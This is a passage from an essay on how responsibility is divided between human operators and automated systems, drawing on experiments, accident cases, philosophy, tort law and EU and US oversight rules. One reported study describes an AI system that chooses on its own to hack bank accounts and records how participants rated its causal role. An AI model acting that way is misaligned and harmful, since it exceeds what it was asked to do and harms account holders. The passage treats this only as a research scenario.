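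The supervisor and the managers said that the operator in the first incident should have consulted the supervisor, an option that the calculation leaves out. A call would have saved the milk, but calling before every flush would take about 3,900 calls a month to prevent one loss of 5,040 shekels, which saves 1.3 shekels per call. Calling only when in doubt would save about 11 shekels per call. But nothing in the incident suggests that the operator was in doubt, so the advice is convincing mainly to someone who already knows which alert was false.

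Five people are too few to show how managers in general judge operators, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They also write that their laboratory experiments had found the same tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, but the later version of the paper on those experiments reports that students rated themselves and others as similarly responsible.

### Drivers who must take over at once

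The dairy's managers may not have realised how little the operator could know, but people may blame an operator just as much when they do recognise such limits. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash. In each, a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time met a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

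In one version the driver had been watching the road. In the others, the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, by choice (for instance, reading the news) or because their mind had wandered.

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but still held them about 10 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than attentive drivers. They rated the car about 65 points and its manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver. How able the driver seemed and whether the driver had chosen the distraction had no detectable effect on ratings of the driver's responsibility. Participants also did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when the driver seemed less able to intervene.

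Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control what happens. One could reply that a driver who reads the news has chosen to give up some of that ability. That reply is less convincing for a driver whose mind wanders, as often happens when people supervise a machine for a long time.

However, the researchers deliberately asked about responsibility broadly, so that participants could consider its causal, legal, moral and role senses together. Manufacturers' terms of use require drivers to be ready to take over at any time. A participant thinking of that duty could give the driver a high rating without believing that the driver could have prevented the crash.

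### Overseers with fewer options

Designers sometimes limit an operator's options to make a system safer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such limits affect the operator's sense of moral responsibility. They had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

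Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

The ResQu model would give those three groups different maximum shares of causal responsibility. Six equally likely actions carry 2.6 bits of uncertainty, and two carry 1 bit. If operators used all six actions equally often overall, their share could therefore be at most 39% with two actions available, 77% with four and 100% with six. People's sense of responsibility seemed to depend much more on whether they had a real choice than on how many actions were available.

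It also didn't depend on whether they could have prevented the last crash, because none of the six actions would have done so. Participants who had several actions to choose from may have thought another one would have worked. Those with one action could still reject it, but Faas and colleagues call this a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not resolve the situation. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected all available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

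The results create a difficulty for designers because the only restriction on options that improved participants' decisions, leaving them a single action, was also the only one that made them feel less responsible. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so they did not shift their lost sense of responsibility onto the developer.

### Users, developers and AI systems

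Because "responsible" can refer to a duty, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about causality separately from blame. In their five experiments, people read about a user and an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated how far each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100. One experiment varied how much the user had decided:

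| Who decided what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

The difference between the first two cases fits Douer and Meyer's view that choosing the action matters. The third case fits less well, because the user chose neither the goal nor the method but received almost the same rating as the user who asked for money.

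Participants also judged people and AI systems differently for the same contribution. They rated a user who told an AI to hack banks at 82, but an AI that told a person to do so at about 56. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to depart from its instructions, so they attribute more of what it does to whoever instructed it.

Another experiment added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the developer as an important cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The rating of the user who had only asked for money then fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Participants rated each party on a separate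 scale, so they did not have to lower one rating when another party was added.

People may also hold a human more responsible because the other member of the team is an AI. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people divided responsibility for a bank team's mistake between its two members. The stories didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants assigned the human employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They also thought the AI had less autonomy, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half the effect in the experiment that measured it.

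In the last of these experiments, participants assigned 8 to 10 points more responsibility to another employee than to themselves in the same position, whether the teammate was an AI or a person. Some of the disagreement between operators and managers at the dairy may therefore have nothing to do with automation.

A court can't find an AI at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harm involving AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

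In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the jurors moved at least some of its fault to the user or the victim instead of all of it to the company. Some of these jurors may have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27% of the judgments, the user or the victim ended up with more than their proportional share.

One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell from four times the victim's to 1.2 times, although the facts of the case were the same.

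These answers are good evidence of how a jury might treat a victim or a user, but they don't show which division of responsibility is right. Researchers can compare people's ratings of causal responsibility with what each party contributed, as Douer and Meyer did with the measured share. Judging blame also requires deciding what duty each party had and what anyone could reasonably expect of them, and agreement among survey respondents can't settle either question.

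## Whether a small contribution means little responsibility

An inspector without a hammer who follows an accurate program will scrap some sound castings and can't tell which ones. Blaming the inspector for those losses seems unfair. The main moral argument for basing responsibility on contribution is that people shouldn't have to answer for results they had no means of improving. Douer and Meyer add that false claims of responsibility can expose operators to unjustified legal liability and make them blame themselves for harm they contributed very little to.

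However, the argument doesn't quite support using the human share as the test, because fairness depends on how much the operator could have improved the result. The inspector who applies a better cutoff to the program's probabilities has a share of 0 under the general formula, but gains the factory 480 points per 1,000 castings. If that inspector stopped doing this, the factory could fairly complain.

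### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this image to people who protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve then stuck open and let more water drain. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that the automation had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about the pipe's problems for weeks and had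 chosen not to shut down the reactor.

These operators made a large contribution. They overrode the automation, and a journalist who covered the accident later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps on. Putting all the blame on them was still unfair, because the control room gave them misleading information. Douer and Meyer cite the crumple zone to support their concern about people who are in the loop but have little influence, but the idea also covers people who have a lot of influence but act on bad information.

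The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is another case of this kind. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but by then the wings were at such a steep angle to the oncoming air that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the correction seem like a mistake. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

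Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. To avoid this result, a designer would have to test the pilot and the autopilot together.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known accidents involving massive overdoses. The operators' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had identified the manufacturer's software as the cause. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a widely publicised accident, when people know who the operator was but not what the controls showed.

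### Having the final say

Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The moral version of this rule is that anyone who accepts the final say also accepts a duty to use it well and must answer for whatever they allow to happen.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, think responsibility requires more than a causal contribution. A person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on has no meaningful control. Even a person who contributes substantially to the outcome may lack it if they can't respond appropriately or don't understand what the system can do. The Air France pilots fit this description.

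Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. An image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition, even if it labels every test photograph correctly. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both parts of the second condition, so nobody is properly responsible.

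Neither condition requires an operator to do anything at the moment of action. A fully automatic system could therefore be under meaningful human control if someone who understood it well had decided where and when to use it. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes, which they measure case by case. The ResQu model doesn't measure a commander's influence through one good decision about deployment, so it can show that the operator isn't controlling a system, but not that the system is outside human control.

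The theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on provides a clear counterexample to using the human share as a measure of moral responsibility. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Yet if the coin is treated as the automation, the person's share is 0, because the result of the toss completely determines the action.

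The coin tosser is responsible because they chose to delegate the decision, a choice most operators didn't make. If a factory instructs an inspector to follow the program, responsibility for relying on it belongs mainly to whoever gave the instruction. But an inspector who can check castings, and quietly decides to follow the program to save effort, is responsible for the same reason as the coin tosser.

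### Failing to find out

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. According to Elish, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault but the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking did not work in self-driving mode. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

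The driver's actual contribution was small in that the car did what it would have done without her. But a driver who watches the road has independent information, and her job was to use it. A low share of causal responsibility can therefore result from neglect.

Suppose the factory inspector works with the badly set program, which flags almost four castings in five, and never uses the hammer. The inspector follows every flag, has a share of 0 and scores 220 points per 1,000 castings. Using the hammer well would have raised the score to 419 and the share to 73%. An investigator should therefore compare the operator's actual share with the optimal share for someone who used all the information reasonably available, because taking the operator's ignorance as given would excuse the people who made the least effort to learn anything.

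A duty to look also depends on whether looking is worth the effort. With the well-set program, the hammer adds only 7 points per 1,000 castings, so tapping every casting is worthwhile only if each tap takes less than 0.007 points' worth of time. With the badly set program, the limit is about 0.2 points. The dairy operators were right to flush tanks without climbing up to check, because checking cost far more than the milk it would save on average.

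Operators may also have a duty to check the system before they rely on it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's collision avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later collision they were powerless to prevent. But every such check depends on the work of engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and designers have a duty to make it possible. If nobody could have found the fault from the cockpit, responsibility goes back to them.

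Some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility requires causation. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio imagines two workers at a chemical plant who must each press a button to prevent an explosion. Both ignore the danger and do nothing. Since the explosion would have happened even if one of them had acted, Sartorio argues that neither failure caused it but both workers are responsible. Chockler and Halpern's definition would instead count each failure as a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. On either view, the workers can't excuse themselves by saying that their inaction made no difference, because each had a duty and the means to carry it out.

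### Answering for a machine one directs

Another objection to basing responsibility on contribution is that it gives too much weight to who does the work. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult starts the robbery, supervises it and would step in if needed. The adult is clearly the one to hold responsible. Nyholm thinks that people who use automated cars and weapons are often in the adult's position, because the machine pursues goals they have set and they can stop it.

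Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, the company insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds Tesla's answer reasonable if the person in the car actively supervises it, and Google's answer reasonable if engineers monitor the car and update it to drive as they think it should. Nyholm leaves open who is most responsible when the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. For such cases, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works.

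The bank robber chose the goal and directed the child. A nominal reviewer typically did neither, since an employer assigned both the reviewer and the machine to the task. Only Nyholm's question about stopping the machine clearly points to the operator in the isolated room who fires when a light goes on. The other questions mostly point to the organisation and its suppliers. Nyholm's argument is therefore a good reason not to clear a manager who started a machine and never intervened, but a weak reason to blame the person whose signature the manager required.

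Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that people and machines produce actions jointly, so nobody can assign responsibility to separate actors. They illustrate this with a composite case about Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and vibrates when his stress rises. The therapists hardly understand the sensor processing they depend on, and the technicians and parents each know only part of what is happening.

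This is a good argument for examining the whole arrangement when something goes wrong, but people still need to be given particular duties. If the wristband starts to misread Noah's stress, someone has to notice and decide whether he should keep wearing it. If a clinic leaves this to the network as a whole, it might not get done.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

All the arguments about small contributions depend on the assumption that one party can cause more of an outcome than another. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein describes the intuitive view that how morally responsible a person is depends partly on "how much" they contributed. In *More of a Cause?*, Sartorio (2020) denies that causes have degrees.

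In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of that argument, Sartorio imagines cooking a bean dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. There is only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans contribute more if the standard is which ingredient comes closer to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro contributes more if the standard is which comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between the two standards, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

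When an operator approves a machine's recommendation, the program has done nearly all the work of deciding, but another program might have produced the same recommendation. The operator adds only one keystroke, but nothing happens without it.

Those who think causation comes in degrees can reply by counting the ways an action qualifies as a cause. Under a test that many legal theorists accept, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. An action either meets this test for a given set or doesn't, but one action may meet it for more sets than another. Suppose scrapping a casting requires the inspector's approval and a flag from at least one of two cameras, and the inspector approves after both cameras flag it. Three sets are sufficient: the inspector and the first camera, the inspector and the second camera, and all three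 together. The inspector is necessary in all three sets. Each camera is necessary only in the set that excludes the other camera. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so by this measure the inspector made 60% of the causal contribution and each camera 20%.

Counting only sets with no unnecessary members lowers the inspector's figure to 50%. The inspector's Shapley value in the same case is two-thirds. Sartorio could take these differences as evidence that no number is correct, although the inspector contributes most under all three methods.

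*Graded causation and moral responsibility* (2024) accepts that a measure can typically satisfy either the necessity standard or the sufficiency standard but not both, and proposes choosing between them based on the measure's purpose. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, a reply to Sartorio, gives the example of someone who gets drunk on moonshine and light beer, where it sounds sensible to say that the moonshine was more of a cause. But an operator's approval and a program's analysis have no common unit like the alcohol in the two drinks.

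Sartorio's argument doesn't affect the calculation of the human share, because the share describes how predictable the operator's actions are over many cases. But it does cast doubt on inferring from a 12% share that the operator caused only a little of a particular loss. If Sartorio is right, operators can't defend themselves by saying that they were a minor cause. They would have to argue that they couldn't have known better, had no real alternative or were doing what their job required, which are usually stronger defences.

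### How tort law divides responsibility

Douer and Meyer compare their measure to comparative responsibility in tort law. The relevant volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* covers cases in which several people with different degrees of blameworthiness may be liable for one injury. The Institute wrote it in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative liability in the United States.

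Section 8 of that volume lists two factors for assigning percentages. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Causal contribution is therefore considered alongside fault. The official commentary also explains causal strength differently from the ResQu model, basing it on how remote the connection is, the timing of each person's conduct, and how the harm compares with the risks the conduct created.

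Courts apply these factors only to people who are already legally responsible. They would normally assign no percentage of the responsibility to an inspector who reasonably followed a good program, whatever the inspector's human share. They could assign a large percentage to a drunk inspector who approved an obvious mistake, even if the program had recommended approval. They would assign none to the program in either case, because tort law divides responsibility among people and organisations and has no direct equivalent to Douer and Meyer's division between a human and a machine.

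State jury instructions also separate causation from the percentages. California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009) applies when a defective product has injured someone who was also careless. The jury chooses a percentage of responsibility only after the defendant proves that the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Florida's Supreme Court corrected instructions that mixed the two steps. It replaced "caused by" with "apportion to each" in several of them, and in *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* (2020) it revised the instructions on defective products because they did not fit those on legal causation and comparative fault.

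Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one of the wrongdoers, even one with a small share of the responsibility. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) reports that Pennsylvania courts were still applying this rule at the time. A party there with 10% of the responsibility could have had to pay the whole award and then try to recover the other 90% from the other wrongdoers.

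Tort law mostly treats liability as all or nothing. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. Even under this proposal, an operator who did nothing wrong would owe nothing, because the contribution must come from wrongdoing.

### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Laws that require a person to oversee automation could require that person to have evidence, skill or power to change the result, or only to be present at the controls. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages, applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Their designers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.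 Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The information in Article 14 is about the system rather than the individual case. An overseer could understand a recruitment program perfectly and have full power to reverse its decisions, yet have no information about the applicants beyond what the program has. The Act has stricter rules for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But two people who compare the same pair of photographs will share many of their errors, so the second check may add less than it seems to.

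Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. This gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent token reviews in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the automated output "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated.

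This comes close to Douer and Meyer's idea that a human with a share near 0 is in the loop only in name. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores, holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But a regulator shouldn't infer from a low share alone that a review is a sham, because a careful reviewer with good evidence will agree with a very accurate system almost every time.

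US policy on autonomous weapons is vaguer. The Defense Department's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training for operators and controls they can readily understand, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Douer and Meyer note that the weapon in their example would comply with the US and British policies of the time, although its operator's share of causal responsibility can be close to 0.

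| Must the human have ... | Evidence about the case? | Competence? | Authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes | Yes, to disregard, reverse or stop |
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Should consider all relevant data | Yes | Yes, to change the decision |
| US weapons directive, 2023 version | No | Yes, through training | "Appropriate" judgment, not approval of each attack |

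All three require more than a human's presence, but none requires the human to have evidence that the automation lacks. Another provision of the GDPR comes closest. When the law allows a fully automated decision, the person affected can often demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An applicant who explains that a missed payment was the bank's mistake gives the reviewer independent information.

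### Giving the operator something to contribute

Designers can also give the operator an independent source of information, such as the hammer. But if that information is easy to record, a designer who mainly wants good decisions should give it to the program. Feeding the sound of each tap into the well-set program through a microphone would raise the score to 748 points per 1,000 castings, compared with 707 when an inspector hears the tap and sees only a flag. The inspector's share would fall to 0. Keeping the sound from the program just to preserve a role for the inspector would lower the factory's score by 41 points. Separate sources make most sense where the information is hard to record, as when a patient mentions something to a doctor in passing.

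Another remedy is to have the operator judge each case before seeing the automation's answer. This keeps the judgement independent and gives the organisation a record it can use to test whether its staff know anything the automation doesn't. But it may also entrench mistakes. In Saad and Meyer's experiment on linked decisions, most people made up their minds in the first stage, so later advice had less effect.

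A fixed rule for combining the two judgements would avoid this. Suppose the inspector, with a sensitivity of 1, records "cracked" or "sound" using the best cutoff for someone working alone. With the badly set program, the best rule is to scrap a casting only if the program flags it and the inspector calls it cracked. This rule scores about 388 points, compared with 220 for the program alone and 345 with the average cutoffs of Douer and Meyer's students, who combined the evidence themselves. The inspector would have a share of about 81% by the short form without making the final decision.

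With the well-set program, the same yes-or-no verdict is useless. A flagged casting that the inspector calls sound still has a 68% chance of being cracked, so the best rule is to follow the program every time. The inspector could help only by recording how clear the note was, because only an exceptionally clear or dull note should change the decision.

The factory could instead send the inspector only the castings the program is unsure about. If it sent those with a crack probability between about 18% and 67%, the inspector would see a fifth of all castings. An inspector who correctly combined the hammer's sound with the displayed probabilities would raise the score from 700 to about 744 points, compared with 748 from tapping every casting. On the castings the inspector saw, the general formula gives a share of about 80%, compared with 22% for an inspector who taps every casting. Real inspectors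 would also do less damage this way, because overriding the program does the most harm when the program is rightly confident.

Under this arrangement, the inspector never sees a casting that the program is confidently wrong about, so the factory should also send a random sample of the castings the program is sure of. The inspector's duties should be reduced to match the smaller workload, since it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for 1,000 castings if the factory shows them only 200.

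Douer and Meyer expect such roles to become harder to find as automation improves. They write that "a choice will have to be made" between fully autonomous systems and limits on developing and using automation. They warn that keeping people in the loop of increasingly intelligent systems could mean including them only to satisfy regulations.

The warning is sound for an operator who does the same task as the machine with the same evidence. But an inspector whose sealed verdict goes into a rule, or who sees only the doubtful castings, has neither been removed from the system nor been kept just for appearance, and the factory hasn't had to use a worse program. Designers can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. This limits where the automation operates, but not what it can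 do there.

The choice becomes real when the automation has all the useful evidence and applies the right values to it, because an operator can then add only delay or errors. Removing that operator would be more honest than keeping them to sign for decisions they can't improve, provided that someone who understands the system is accountable for its use. A lender in this position could move its reviewers from routine applications to appeals, where applicants can give them information the credit model didn't have.
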